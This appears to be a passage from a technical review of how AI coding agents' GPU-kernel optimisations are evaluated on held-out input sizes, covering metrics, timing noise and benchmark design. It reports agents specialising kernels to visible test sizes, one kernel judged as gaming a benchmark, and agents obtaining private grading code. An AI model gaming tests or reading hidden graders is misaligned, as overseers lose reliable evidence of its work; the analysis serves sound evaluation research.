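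Gallego calls a property like this an enumerable axis because it has so few likely values that a programmer or model can write a case for each. The modulus in well-known cryptographic schemes is another example. Kyber uses 3329, Dilithium 8380417 and Falcon 12289, and a model trained on the standards can write code for all three even if the prompt omits them.

A size drawn from a range of 100,000 possibilities is much harder to guess, if the draw isn't limited to round numbers. The same is true of the distribution of the input data, as in the task with heavily skewed values, where Gallego found no branch written for the held-out data. The theory of leaked feedback supports this advice for programs that check for individual values, but not for programs that check for broad ranges.

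For values that do need hiding, Gallego's released code automatically checks that known held-out identifiers are absent from the prompt. This would catch a modulus copied into a task description, but not a visible list, such as 8, 16 and 32, that suggests the missing value.

### Publishing the generator but not the configurations

Younesian and colleagues do not release the configurations they used in AgentKernelArena, so that future agents cannot prepare for them, but they publish the script that generates new ones. Other researchers can repeat the procedure, but they will probably get different shapes because a language model writes them. If two laboratories report different rates, the shapes may account for part of the difference.

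The script used Cursor Agent with Opus 4.6, one of the eight pairings under test, to write the configurations for all 196 tasks. The agent did not see these shapes while it optimised the kernels, but the same model may overlook the same kind of input, such as an empty batch, both when writing a kernel and when choosing test configurations. It might also be good at anticipating the shapes that it would itself choose. Younesian and colleagues used only one generator, so their results cannot show whether either effect changed the comparison between models.

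Users of the benchmark can avoid the overlap by generating shapes with a tool and model that are not under test, since AMD's instructions from July 2026 let them choose between Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. The script writes the shapes to a folder that Git ignores, which prevents users from publishing them by accident but does not stop a program on the same machine from reading them. OpenAI reported in 2026 that agents had obtained private grading code, so keeping a configuration secret also requires controls on what the agent can access.

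A simpler precaution against leaks during the search is to generate the withheld shapes after the agent has finished. AMD's procedure allows this because the user starts the held-out evaluation by hand at that point. The agent can still guess shapes it has no file to read from, so they also need to be unpredictable.

### Showing the agent more sizes

Another response to size specialisation is to make more sizes visible. *AutoKernel* (Jaber and Jaber, 2026) describes an agent that repeatedly edits one kernel and keeps a version if it is correct and more than 1% faster than the current best. Before timing a version, the harness checks it on 8 to 10 input shapes and three number formats. For matrix multiplication, the shapes range from 128 × 128 matrices to the long, narrow ones in language models. A further check uses dimensions of 1,023, 4,097 and 1,537, which expose errors in handling leftover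 elements.

These checks take about 30 seconds of each 90-second round, but they reveal errors while the agent can still repair them. GPT-5.5 or Opus would probably have used the next round to fix a kernel that failed at 1,023, whereas a held-out test at that size would only have recorded the failure.

But the agent can see every one of those shapes, so it can write a special case for each. The awkward dimensions also test correctness, so a very slow kernel could still pass. Jaber and Jaber's published timings on an NVIDIA H100 do not show how well the method works, because they appear to come from the starter kernels supplied with the system rather than kernels the agent had optimised.

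### Checking unseen shapes during the search

In *CompoundingKernel*, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026) test kernels on additional input shapes during the search. Their system at Amazon ran more than a thousand agent sessions at once, all using Claude Opus 5.5, on the 235 problems of SOL-ExecBench, a public NVIDIA benchmark. The agents know the benchmark's input shapes and time their kernels on them. Whenever a kernel becomes the best so far in a run, separate software tests it on extreme input values and on other shapes, including new combinations of the known dimensions and sizes above the known range.

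By November 2026 the software had checked 94.9% of the new bests. Of those, 95.9% passed, 1.8% failed and 2.3% received neither verdict. Limiting the check to new bests kept the workload manageable, since only 2.6% of all candidates needed one.

A kernel that fails no longer counts as the best, and the failure is reported to the language model that directs the search. In one problem from the training of an image model, the fastest early kernel was 5.73 times as fast as the benchmark's baseline but failed on some of the extra shapes. It used low-precision arithmetic, and its rounding error grew with the length of the sums. Two repairs reduced the speedup to 4.17 but made the kernel pass on all six extra shapes. The search continued from this version and reached a speedup of 15.20.

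A test held back until the end could not have produced that improvement. However, the extra shapes become visible configurations in the sense used here, even if no agent ever sees their dimensions, because their results decide which version the search keeps. The 95.9% pass rate therefore comes from a search guided by the same check, and an independent test of the final kernels would need fresh shapes. The rate also measures only correctness, so a kernel that ran ten times slower on a new shape could still pass unless it timed out.

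Qu and colleagues also withhold the official benchmark scores from the agents. This guards against fitting the kernels to quirks of the official timing system, but it does not replace testing on a held-out size, because the agents already know the shapes used in the benchmark.

### Separate sets for search, selection and the final test

An experimenter who uses three sets of cases can run an extra check during the search and still have an independent result at the end. *VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) does this for a different kind of program. Its optimiser edits the prompts, tools and procedures around a coding model, which then tries to fix reported faults in software projects.

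Training uses 110 tasks, validation 50 and the final test 108. The optimiser can read everything that happened on the training tasks. On the validation tasks it learns only the success rate, the identifiers of tasks that its last edit fixed or broke, whether those changes held up on a second run, and how often its code raised errors. It never sees what the validation tasks contain. The validation results determine which version to keep, and the test tasks are used only at the end.

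Choosing a version by validation score gave a test result equal to or better than the last version's in 15 of 18 runs. The gains were up to 6.8 percentage points, and the losses in the other three runs were at most 1.6 points. Wang and colleagues warn that the validation score can be too high, since it guides the edits as well as the choice of version.

The same division would suit kernel searches that find a good general program early and later replace it with a specialised one. The agent would receive full timings for the search sizes, the harness would use the validation sizes to choose among the successive incumbents, and the experimenter would run the chosen kernel once on the final sizes. Kernel tasks have far fewer cases to divide than Wang and colleagues had, so the choice of sizes matters more. For example, if the validation widths are 192 and 1,536, a final width of 768 adds little,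 because all three are three times a power of two. A width of 1,021 would add a test of how the kernel handles leftover columns.

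## How should a held-out result be read?

Opus 4.7's final kernel for the gravity task in Metal-Sci was 2.83 times as fast as the seed on the visible sizes and 1.24 times as fast on the held-out size, 512 bodies. This result counts as a transfer because 1.24 exceeds the 1.05 threshold, but it looks much worse on other measures.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer | 1.24 ≥ 1.05 | yes |
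| Generalisation gap | (2.83 − 1.24) / 2.83 | 56% of the speedup lost |
| Share of the gain kept | (1.24 − 1) / (2.83 − 1) | 13% |
| Share kept on a log scale | log 1.24 / log 2.83 | 21% |

Younesian and colleagues calculate the generalisation gap in AgentKernelArena from mean speedups. The gap is hard to interpret without the speedup itself. For example, a kernel that runs only as fast as the seed on the withheld sizes has a gap of 90% if its speedup on the search sizes was 10x, but only 9% if it was 1.10x.

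The share of the gain kept doesn't have that problem, but it is unstable when the gain is small. Gemini 3.1 Pro's fluid simulation had a speedup of 1.06 on the visible grids and 1.16 on the held-out one, so it "kept" 267% of its gain. Printing the two speedups side by side is safer.

Reducing a result to a pass or fail with a threshold discards even more information. Opus's kernel for one hashing task fell from 1.63 to 1.06 and passed, while Gemini's bucket-sorting kernel fell from 6.87 to 1.02 and failed. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) re-ran 13 command-line tasks from the Terminal-Bench benchmark in which the test measures a quantity such as running time but records only whether it meets a limit. On a portfolio-optimisation task, every run by Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed, although Opus 5's median speedup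 was 10.9 and the other two models' was 1.3.

Raising the threshold would not help much. When Dong and colleagues set the threshold for a collection of programming contests at the winner's score, 89% of the older models scored zero on every problem. Requiring a kernel to keep half of its speedup would also only move the threshold.

### What the ratio compares

A self-speedup can change because the seed's performance changes. Gemini's sampler was 10.7 times as fast as the seed on the visible dimensions and 17.6 times as fast at the held-out dimension, 24. The sampler's throughput rose only slightly, from 8.7% of the chip's peak to 9.7%. Most of the increase in speedup came from the seed's throughput falling from about 0.8% of peak to 0.55%.

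The visible figure is also an average over three sizes, while the held-out figure comes from one. Suppose Opus's gravity kernel had speedups of 1.0 with 256 bodies, 3.0 with 1,024 and 7.6 with 2,048. The geometric mean would be 2.83, and a speedup of 1.24 with 512 bodies would fall between the results for the two nearest sizes. The optimisation would help more when there are more bodies, and nothing would have gone wrong at 512. These three speedups are invented, but the harness records the real ones for every search, so an experimenter can compare the held-out result with its neighbours instead of the average.

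AgentKernelArena's gap has the same weakness, since the visible and unseen sets contain different mixtures of shapes. The speedup of one Triton kernel that Younesian and colleagues examine ranged from 1.55 to 2.40 across the visible shapes and was greatest for large matrices. A set of unseen shapes with a higher proportion of large matrices would give that kernel a negative gap, as if it had improved on inputs it was never tuned for. This may partly explain why some agents' HIP kernels did up to 23% better on unseen shapes.

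### Programs that drop out of the speed figures

A speedup is meaningless on an input for which the program gives the wrong answer. AMD's evaluator therefore sorts each task into one of four outcomes, depending on whether the original and optimised kernels are each correct on the held-out shapes. The counts here are invented.

| Original | Optimised | Label | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct | correct | both_pass | 18 |
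| correct | wrong | opt_regression | 2 |
| wrong | wrong | both_fail | 3 |
| wrong | correct | opt_improvement | 1 |

Conditional correctness is 18 out of 20, or 90%, because it excludes the four tasks where the original failed. The optimised kernels' plain success rate is 19 out of 24, or 79%. The conditional figure is the fairer measure of the damage an agent did, but the plain rate is closer to what a user of the kernels would experience.

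AgentKernelArena assigns these labels to whole tasks, and its standard test requires correct output on every shape, so one failure among eight shapes appears to be enough to fail a task. If so, a task is excluded from the calculation when its original kernel fails on one extreme shape, even if the agent's version introduced failures on the other seven.

An agent that changes nothing scores 100% on conditional correctness and has a gap of zero, so neither figure means much without the visible speedup.

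The gap covers only tasks where both programs pass, so it can make a mixed result look good. When Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex wrote HIP kernels from PyTorch code, its mean speedup was 5.20 on the visible shapes and 5.50 on the unseen ones, a gap of −6%. But conditional correctness was 90.3%, so about one task in ten no longer had a working program. In their main results, Younesian and colleagues count a failed program as a speedup of zero. Doing the same here would reduce the unseen mean to roughly 5.50 × 0.903 = 4.97 and turn the gap into a loss of about 4%.

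Even the rise from 5.20 to 5.50 may mean nothing. The visible mean had a standard deviation of 0.22 across Codex's three runs, and the 5.50 excludes the kernels that failed, whereas the 5.20 includes all 24 tasks.

Omitting one failed program can change a mean speedup substantially. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 produced a HIP kernel for a loss function that was 28.9 times as fast as the original, but the kernel had a fixed limit of 32 channels and failed on a shape with 37. The agent's mean visible speedup across 24 HIP tasks was 6.69, but would be about 5.7 without this kernel. A comparison of visible and unseen means should therefore use the same programs on both sides and report the failed ones separately.

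### Correct but slower

Testing only for correctness would have caught only two of the 16 failures in Gallego's two suites: the sampler that produced wrong samples and the kernel that used the wrong constant. All nine kernels with a neglected path for unseen configurations gave correct answers on the held-out configuration, but eight of them ran slower than the seed.

A fixed time limit would be a poor substitute for timing the seed. GPT-5.5's Fourier transform took more than four times as long as the seed, but it would still have passed under a generous limit.

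### Averages over many programs

If one kernel is four times as fast as its seed and another is a quarter as fast, the arithmetic mean of the two speedups is 2.125, so the kernels appear to be about twice as fast as their seeds. Dividing each seed's speed by its kernel's speed instead gives ratios of 0.25 and 4, which have the same mean, so the seeds appear to be about twice as fast as the kernels. The geometric mean is 1 in both cases.

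The choice between arithmetic and geometric means makes a large difference. The HIP kernels with an arithmetic mean speedup of 6.69 have a geometric mean of 3.31. For Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 on Triton, the arithmetic mean was 2.00 with a standard deviation of 0.72 between runs, while the geometric mean was 1.26 with a standard deviation of 0.02.

One kernel can dominate an arithmetic mean. Cursor Agent with GPT-5.3-Codex had an arithmetic mean speedup of 1.65 over 148 Triton tasks but a geometric mean of 1.04, with a standard deviation of 7.64 across tasks. One kernel with a speedup of about 94 and 147 kernels averaging about 1.02 would produce almost exactly these figures. If so, and if the exceptional kernel kept its speedup on unseen shapes, the other 147 could all have fallen to 0.86 without pushing the generalisation gap above 10%. The small gaps on Triton are therefore weak evidence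 for Younesian and colleagues' view that the optimisations there are general.

A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Younesian and colleagues calculate it only for correct programs. The mean therefore leaves out failures, and a count of them has to appear next to it.

Dong and colleagues derive a logarithmic score from two requirements. The score should depend only on the ratio of a result to its baseline, so that the unit doesn't matter. And credit should add up when improvements multiply, so that doubling the speed and then tripling it earns the credit for 2 plus the credit for 3. The only continuous functions that satisfy $f(xy)=f(x)+f(y)$ are multiples of the logarithm. If $J$ is the measured quantity, $J_{\text{base}}$ the baseline and $J_{\text{ref}}$ a good reference solution, the score for a valid result is

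$$s=\min\left(3,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{\log(J/J_{\text{base}})}{\log(J_{\text{ref}}/J_{\text{base}})}\right)\right).$$

The baseline and any invalid result score 0, and the reference scores 1. On the programming contests, the top 5% of tasks accounted for 79% of a linear score but 11% of the logarithmic score.

The cap of 3 is a convention, but some cap is necessary. If the reference is only 1.001 times as fast as the baseline, a program with a speedup of 1.5 earns about 400 times the reference's credit. Dong and colleagues found a task like this in SWE-fficiency, a benchmark of code speedups, and calculate that it would have made up a third of the uncapped score. The log-scale share for Opus's gravity kernel, 21%, uses the same kind of ratio, with the visible speedup as the reference. Such a share is equally erratic when the visible speedup is only 1.05 or 1.06.

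The floor at zero is a serious drawback for held-out results. A kernel that runs at 0.23 times the seed's speed gets the same score as one that matches the seed, so the slowdowns that the test is meant to find don't show up in the score. The logarithm of the held-out self-speedup, without a floor, does show them, and its average over programs is the logarithm of the geometric mean of the self-speedups.

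### When the hardware leaves no room

A kernel can fail to transfer without any fault in its code. If the seed reaches a fraction $f$ of the roofline at the held-out size, no kernel can be more than $1/f$ times as fast as the seed. Transfer requires a speedup of at least 1.05, so it is impossible when $f$ is above about 95%.

Opus's sound-wave simulation met this limit. Its seed already ran at 97% of the roofline on the held-out cube, so the speedup there could not exceed 1.03. If the visible speedup of 1.26 came entirely from the smallest cube, the speedup on that cube was 1.26³, or about 2. The cache probably explains the difference. Each time step reads or writes 12 bytes per point, or about 3 MB for the smallest cube and 25 MB for the held-out one, which is slightly more than the cache can hold.

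The other case is Gemini's number-theoretic transform, called the Goldilocks transform after the prime it uses. The visible inputs take up at most 4 MB, while the held-out input, with 2²⁰ points, takes about 16 MB. Gallego attributes the loss of Gemini's speedup on the larger input to a memory limit, noting that all three models' kernels had a speedup of about 1.01 there. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because only Gemini's search had found an improvement on the visible sizes.

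In both cases, the held-out size could not test the optimisation. Counting such a result as a failure overstates overfitting, but counting it as a success would also be wrong because the memory limit might hide a flaw in the kernel. The experimenter can avoid the problem by timing the seed at the proposed held-out size before the search and choosing another size if the seed is already close to the roofline.

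A kernel running far below the roofline may still have little room to get faster. In the gravity task, the seed reached about 1.3% of the chip's peak at the held-out size, yet all three models' gains shrank there. Opus's fell from 2.83 to 1.24, Gemini's from 2.00 to 1.50 and GPT-5.5's from 2.19 to 1.37. A likely reason is that 512 bodies give the GPU too little parallel work, a limit that a roofline based on arithmetic speed does not include. When separate searches all lose part of their gain at the same size, the cause is more likely to be the size itself than a shortcut in any one kernel.

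### How much of a small drop is noise?

The heat-flow task in Metal-Sci is an accidental test of the timings. Neither Opus nor GPT-5.5 found a kernel that beat the seed, so both searches ended with the seed unchanged and their held-out self-speedups should have been 1.00. Gallego's table gives 0.86 for Opus and 0.82 for GPT-5.5.

The roofline fractions printed beside those ratios imply that the seed ran at about 98% of the roofline when timed as the baseline, but the same program ran at 84% when timed as Opus's result and at 80% when timed as GPT-5.5's. Unless the harness ran the wrong file, timing noise alone produced apparent slowdowns of 14% and 18%.

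Gallego found that a held-out result could shift by tens of percentage points between sessions, depending on the GPU's temperature and which data remained in the cache. He therefore timed the seed and all three models' kernels again in a single session and relied on the ratios. This was a sensible precaution, but it was not enough, because these two ratios come from that session. Taking the median of ten runs was not enough either. Runs in quick succession share much the same temperature and cache contents, so the median removes brief disturbances but leaves slower ones.

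Eight of the wins that failed to transfer have held-out ratios between 0.88 and 0.97, closer to 1 than the ratio for either of those false slowdowns. Three are from Metal-Sci: GPT-5.5's magnet simulation (0.88), Opus's magnet simulation (0.94) and Opus's fluid simulation (0.97). Gallego's August 2026 paper repeats his May paper's ratios for these kernels and reports no new measurements of them. It tests timing noise only on four seed programs from Metal-ZK.

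Some of the three results are more doubtful than others. Opus's magnet kernel also ran at 0.96 times the seed's speed on both of the larger visible grids, so its slowdown has some independent support. GPT-5.5's magnet kernel lost its gain because it has no fast path for the held-out width, but that alone doesn't explain why it would be 12% slower than the seed. The fluid simulation's data fit easily in the cache, as the heat-flow task's do, and its ratio of 0.97 is not evidence of a slowdown. If the error were as large as GPT-5.5's in the heat-flow task, the true ratio could be about 1.18, which would count as a transfer.

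The other five are from Metal-ZK and are better supported. Gallego repeated each measurement in that suite three times with fresh memory buffers and took the median. He also measured the search score of each of the four seeds eight times. Three of the scores varied by 0.1 to 0.6%, including the one for Poseidon2, a hash function that takes up most of the running time in three of the five kernels. Drops of 5 to 10% are therefore probably real, although he measured the noise on seeds at the visible sizes, not on the final kernels at the held-out sizes. The score of the fourth seed, the Goldilocks transform, varied by about 10% because its runs last a millisecond or less, so a win of 1.05 on that task could easily be noise.

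Noise also affects the successes. Gemini's fluid simulation, at 1.16, and Opus's kernel for adding two long vectors, at 1.17, each passed based on a single measurement from the same Metal-Sci session. Only large effects, such as the Fourier transform's 0.23, are safe from errors of this size.

Gallego treats small drops inconsistently. In the August paper, he attributes held-out results just below 1 to timing noise if the search found no real gain on the visible sizes, but he looks for a fault in the kernel if it found one. A visible gain makes a hidden weakness more likely, but it doesn't make the held-out timing more accurate.

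### Finding the cause of a drop

The experimenter should first repeat the measurement. If the seed's time and the kernel's time each have an independent random error of 3%, their ratio has an error of about 4.2%, so a single reading of 0.94 is compatible with no change. Averaging sixteen pairs of readings reduces the error to about 1%. Alternating the two programs within each pair helps cancel slow changes in temperature, and restarting the process between pairs gives each pair a fresh cache. The experimenter should also time the seed against a second copy of itself. If that ratio varies between 0.85 and 1.15, a threshold of 1.05 can't distinguish a real change from noise on that task.

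The kernel also needs to be timed again at the visible sizes, because the search kept the version with the best measured time. Among ten equally fast candidates whose scores vary by 10%, the best-scoring one will look about 15% faster than it is, so a later measurement will seem to show a loss even at the sizes the agent was tuning for. The seed has to run on the same machine and in the same session as the kernel. Dong and colleagues recommend this for any reference program, and recommend using the results in the score only as ratios.

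If the drop persists, the next step is to check how close the seed comes to the roofline at the held-out size. For GPT-5.5's magnet simulation, the seed reached only about 11% of the roofline, so memory bandwidth does not explain the missing gain. Other models' kernels for the same task, if any exist, provide a check on limits the roofline leaves out.

After that, the experimenter should time both programs at several nearby sizes. For the magnet kernel, these might include widths of 512, 1,024, 1,534, 1,536, 1,538 and 2,048. If the optimised program is faster than the seed at 1,024 and 2,048 but not at 512, it has probably been tuned for the exact visible sizes. If it is also faster at 512, it probably has a fast path for all powers of two.

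| Result of the sweep | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Faster than the seed only at the exact visible sizes | Branches that name those sizes |
| Faster at multiples of some number and slow in between | Code that assumes full tiles or a convenient width |
| Fast up to a certain size, then slow or wrong | A limit on a table, buffer or loop |
| Gain fades gradually, and other kernels lose speed at the same sizes | A hardware limit |

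Reading the code comes last, because optimised kernels often contain special cases, and a reader who already knows that a kernel failed can easily blame one of them for a drop that was only noise. The timings show which sizes need an explanation, and the code can then provide it. Gallego's grading rules require every verdict to cite results for each configuration that show where the gain came from, along with either a particular piece of code or measurements showing that the hardware was the limit.

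Even with these rules, some cases require judgement. Gallego's two graders examined 21 kernels, made up of the 16 failures and five others with special code for a held-out configuration. They agreed on the exact category for 15 kernels and on whether the result was harmless for 18. Repeated timings would probably have settled their disagreement over Opus's magnet and fluid simulations more reliably than another grader.

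## Is tuning for known sizes a fault or a legitimate optimisation?

An experimenter who traces a drop to code written for particular sizes must still decide whether that code is at fault. *KernelBench-Verified*, whose hidden test changes the input's values but never its shape, defends fixed sizes as ordinary engineering. Younesian and colleagues treat them as a defect in AgentKernelArena. In all of the KernelBench tasks and some of AgentKernelArena's, a model receives a PyTorch program and must write a faster kernel, so nearly the same code can pass one test and fail the other.

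### A loop fixed at 64 channels

The main example in *KernelBench-Verified* is a kernel that GPT-5.5 wrote for an image-processing task. The task applies a convolution, which here produces 64 values (channels) for each pixel, and then several other operations, the last of which combines a pixel's channels into a single number. GPT-5.5 merged everything after the convolution into one kernel. In that kernel, a single thread loops over all the channels of a pixel, and the loop's upper limit is fixed at 64.

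The kernel runs 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch. The loop limit is fixed at compile time, so the compiler can write out all 64 steps and keep the intermediate values in registers. If the limit were set only at run time, the compiler could not unroll the loop this way and might have to move values to slower memory. Other common techniques also depend on known sizes, such as reserving a fixed amount of shared memory or loading four numbers at once from aligned addresses. The paper argues that a test at other shapes would measure robustness to a change of shape rather than the quality of the optimisation.

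This is right about the hardware, but the figure of 2.2 does not measure how much the fixed limit helps. PyTorch runs the operations one after another and writes the results to main memory in between, so merging them would save time whether or not the loop's limit was fixed. Opus 4.7's Hamiltonian Monte Carlo sampler is better evidence. Its speed in eight dimensions rose eightfold in the round when the model made the dimension a compile-time constant.

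The fixed limit also makes the kernel unsafe at larger sizes. The loop stops early if there are fewer than 64 channels, but with 128 channels it ignores the second half and reports no error. The final operation takes the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, so if the channels have similar values, leaving out half of them lowers the result by about ln 2, or 0.69, far more than the benchmark's tolerance of 0.001. Two language models that audited the fastest kernels both classed this one as a hack. The researchers overruled them because the kernel is correct for the configuration in the task.

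They also overruled the two models on another GPT-5.5 kernel, for a vision transformer, and that decision is harder to defend. The kernel adds up only the first 128 terms of each dot product. The test uses vectors of that length, but the reference program's default length is 512, at which the kernel would leave out three-quarters of the terms.

The fixed limit makes both kernels fast, but they fail silently because the program doesn't check the input against it. The program could compare the number of channels with 64 before launching the kernel, and call PyTorch if there are more. The check would take almost no time and leave the unrolled loop as it is.

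### What the original program implies

Younesian and colleagues regard testing on unseen configurations as a prerequisite for using agent-written kernels responsibly in production. They took 118 of their tasks from vLLM, a system for serving language models, where the number of tokens changes from one request to the next. In such a system, a kernel whose limits come from a few test shapes will eventually receive a larger input.

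Their instructions to the agent are less explicit. They print the prompt for a kernel that multiplies each token by its assigned weight matrix. That prompt requires the agent to keep the function's signature and match the reference output within a tolerance, but it gives no range of shapes. The evaluator takes the range from the original program, so the replacement must handle every shape the original handles.

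That is a sensible rule for replacing a kernel already in use, because callers rely on whatever the old one could do. It is much harder to meet for an agent that starts from PyTorch code, because the agent must match PyTorch's whole range of inputs after seeing only a handful of examples.

The evaluator also gives very different failures the same label. Cursor's model Composer 2 wrote a token-counting kernel with an operation that accepts only powers of two, and Triton could not compile it at one unseen shape. Opus 4.6's version of a recurrent operation ran normally on an unseen shape but returned values off by as much as 4.70. A caller can catch the compilation error and run the original kernel instead, but gets no warning that the returned values are wrong.

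### Declaring which shapes count

*Kernel Contracts* (Veit, 2026) argues that nobody can settle such disputes until someone writes down what a kernel is supposed to do. It proposes a written contract with eight parts. The most important here is the precondition, which states the inputs the kernel must handle, such as matrices whose dimensions are all multiples of 16. Other parts define the correct output, the permitted error and the test procedure.

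One of the paper's standard contracts requires the kernel to meet its specification at every shape in the declared class, and the tester checks this at shapes in the class that the benchmark did not use. A kernel declared for multiples of 64 may therefore fail at a width of 193 but not at 192, while one declared for any width has to work at both.

A contract can also specify what a kernel must do with inputs outside the class. Veit's example for FlashAttention-3 allows head dimensions of 64, 128 and 256 and requires an error message for anything else. The tester tries each permitted value and the integers on either side of it, such as 127 and 129 for 128. A kernel that returns a wrong answer at 96 without an error violates the contract, even though 96 is not among the nine test values.

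A contract is useful for testing only if it states the right promise, and Veit's own case study shows how easily a tester can get that wrong. The study covers kernels that Lange and colleagues' agent wrote for KernelBench, some of which cheated. Veit assumes the kernels were meant to work for matrices of any size and proposes testing them on random held-out shapes. But KernelBench's tasks fix the shape, so there was no such promise. *KernelBench-Verified* interprets the same tasks in the opposite way.

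Another weakness is that the contracts cover only correctness. Most of the optimisations that failed to transfer in Gallego's suites were slow but gave correct answers, so they would satisfy any such contract. To rule them out, a contract would need a clause on speed, such as "no slower than the seed at any shape in the class".

A developer whose kernel fails can also narrow the claim. Veit lists this as a legitimate remedy, and it is honest if users are told. But it allows any kernel to pass, because the developer can always reduce the class to the shapes that work. *CAKE* (2026) describes a system in which agents and a compiler optimise kernels together, and it prevents such narrowing by declaring the valid shapes before tuning begins. The code that chooses between kernel variants may divide up that range, but the developer may not add convenient shapes to the evaluation afterwards.

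### The same code under different instructions

Metal-ZK requires general code, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's wrong constant for the second prime clearly breaches the instructions. GPT-5.5's 64-channel loop would also breach them if the harness supplied 128 channels. But Opus 4.7's sampler would be a good answer to a KernelBench task fixed at 32 dimensions, because the mistake that breaks it at 24 would have no effect.

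Opus's sumcheck kernel is a less clear-cut case. It was correct but slower than the seed on the held-out configuration. The model was told that the kernel had to behave generally, but also that its score depended on speed at the listed sizes. The instructions didn't mention speed at other sizes. Gallego counts the kernel as gaming the benchmark, which is fair if "general" includes being reasonably fast, but a model could interpret the instructions differently.

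Gallego objects to tuning a program for the measured case and neglecting the others, but not to special cases in general. Opus's kernel for the Poseidon2 hash function has separate code for each of the three state widths given in the task, and he accepts its small held-out gain as genuine because Opus tuned all three equally.

He also concludes that "contract language does not help", because the sumcheck kernel complied with the wording of its instructions and still specialised. That is a warning about relying on wording in prompts. It does not count against Veit's proposal, which uses the wording to define what counts as a fault and attaches a test to every promise to check whether the program has that fault.

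### Four kinds of use

How much a performance drop on withheld sizes matters depends on which sizes the program will be run on in practice and how it handles sizes it was not tuned for.

| Use | Is a drop on an unseen size a fault? | Slow | Refuses to run | Silently wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed model shape | No | Harmless | Useful warning | Harmless until the model changes |
| Known menu of shapes | Only if the size is on the menu | Acceptable off the menu | Acceptable off the menu | Dangerous everywhere |
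| General library | Yes, within the declared range | Fault if slower than the old version | Fault within the range, correct outside it | Worst case |
| Compiler that specialises at run time | Only if the fallback is wrong or too slow | Expected on the first call | Harmless if the fallback takes over | Fault |

*EdgeKernelBench* (2026), a benchmark for small devices, defines each task by fixed dimensions and can note the application they come from. If the application always uses those dimensions, a held-out size tests something no user needs. Ouyang and colleagues claim more broadly that progress on KernelBench translates directly into faster practical kernels. For a fixed-shape kernel, this is true only if the shape used in practice is the same.

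However, few programs have a completely fixed shape. Training fixes the number of channels in an image model, but the batch size and image dimensions may still vary. A contract can fix the channel count and leave the other two open, and the experimenter should then withhold batch sizes and image dimensions from the search.

*Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) lists 440 frequently used shapes for 30 operations in production systems. One normalisation operation has 56 shapes but only 2.5% of the benchmark's weight, while an attention operation with 8 shapes has 4.0%. If an agent sees three of the 56 shapes and writes a kernel that is slow on the other 53, it has failed at the real task. The simplest remedy is to show the agent all 56, since hiding shapes that the kernel is certain to run on has no benefit.

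Shapes outside the menu still turn up when somebody deploys a new model. A slow path for them may be acceptable if they are rare. Suppose GPT-5.5's Fourier transform runs 2.95 times as fast as the seed on every listed cube and 0.23 times as fast on cubes with 256 points to a side. Let $p$ be the share of the seed's running time that the larger cubes take up. The new kernel saves time overall if

$$\frac{1-p}{2.95}+\frac{p}{0.23}<1,$$

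which means that $p$ has to be below about 16%. A cube of 256 has eight times as many points as a cube of 128. If running time grows in proportion, and all the other calls use cubes of 128, roughly one large cube in every forty calls is enough to cancel the benefit. No comparable calculation can excuse a wrong answer, because the saving in time does not offset the damage.

A held-out size is most useful for testing a general library, provided it lies in the declared range, because "a library takes whatever shape the caller passes" (*CAKE*). Such a library can still include specialised code. *CAKE* first optimises kernels for individual shapes, then groups the shapes, adds checks that select a variant for each group, and sends everything else to an explicit fallback. Its timings include the selection time, which a comparison of the individual kernels would miss.

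In a library, refusing a shape within the declared range is a failure, but a much less serious one than silently returning a wrong result. Opus 4.7's feed-forward kernel, which stops with an error above 32 rows, could go into a library if the selection code sent larger inputs to the original program. The combination would be 9.6 times as fast as the original on small inputs and about as fast on the rest. A benchmark that scores this kernel the same as a silently wrong one hides how easy it is to repair. Scoring a refusal at the original program's speed would remove the penalty without rewarding the agent, because a speedup of 1 does not count as a transfer.

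A compiler can generate code for a specific input shape at run time, once the shape is known. *Deep Learning Compilers* (2026) compares this with a single reusable kernel on a simple element-by-element computation at four new input sizes. Compiling separately for each size took 2.529 seconds in total. The reusable kernel took 0.757 seconds to compile once and less than 0.2 milliseconds at each further size, but it ran 3.2 to 10.8% slower than the specialised kernels.

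Separate compilation therefore takes about 1.77 seconds longer at the start. It recovers that time only after the specialised kernels have run for a total of 16 to 55 seconds, depending on which slowdown applies. At 50 microseconds per call, that is about 330,000 to 1.1 million calls. A service should specialise if it runs the same four shapes all day, and use the general kernel if it receives a new shape every few seconds.

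With such a compiler, a slow first call at an unseen size follows from the design and does not indicate overfitting. It becomes a fault if the service guarantees a fast response to every request. A harness that discards warm-up runs, as Gallego's does, would not record the delay, so the experimenter has to time the first call separately. The held-out test also has to include a size at which specialisation fails. Composer 2's token-counting kernel failed in this way when Triton could not compile it, which would have done little harm if the system had fallen back to the original kernel.

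## Does the check work for heuristics and systems algorithms too?

A kernel has one right answer for each input, within a small tolerance, so the input size mainly affects how long the answer takes. Many programs that optimisation agents write are heuristics, which are quick rules for problems whose best solution would take too long to find. Examples include packing items into bins, planning delivery routes and choosing which data to keep in a cache. Two heuristics can both give valid answers to the same problem, but one answer can be much better than the other.

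Raw scores at different sizes are hard to compare, because a thousand items need more bins than a hundred under any rule. Researchers therefore usually measure the optimality gap,

$$\gamma=\frac{f-f^{*}}{f^{*}},$$

where $f$ is the cost of the heuristic's solution and $f^{*}$ is the lowest possible cost, or a lower bound on it. For bin packing, the simplest bound is the total size of the items divided by the capacity of a bin, rounded up. If the bound is 400 bins and the rule uses 412, the gap is 3%. Like the roofline, the bound may be out of reach. Items of size 60 cannot share a bin of capacity 100, so even a perfect packing of such items has a gap of about 67%.

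### A packing rule that does better on longer sequences

In online bin packing, each item has to go into a bin before the next one arrives. A standard rule, best fit, puts the item in the fullest bin that has room for it. FunSearch (2023) evolved alternatives to this rule. One search used 20 sequences of 120 items, with sizes drawn uniformly from 20 to 100 and bins of capacity 150. Another used five sequences of 5,000 items, with sizes drawn from a hump-shaped Weibull distribution with a mean of about 40 and bins of capacity 100. FunSearch then tested the rules on sequences of the same length and on longer ones.

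| Item sizes | Number of items | Gap, best fit | Gap, evolved rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 120 | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| Uniform | 250 | 6.06% | 4.19% |
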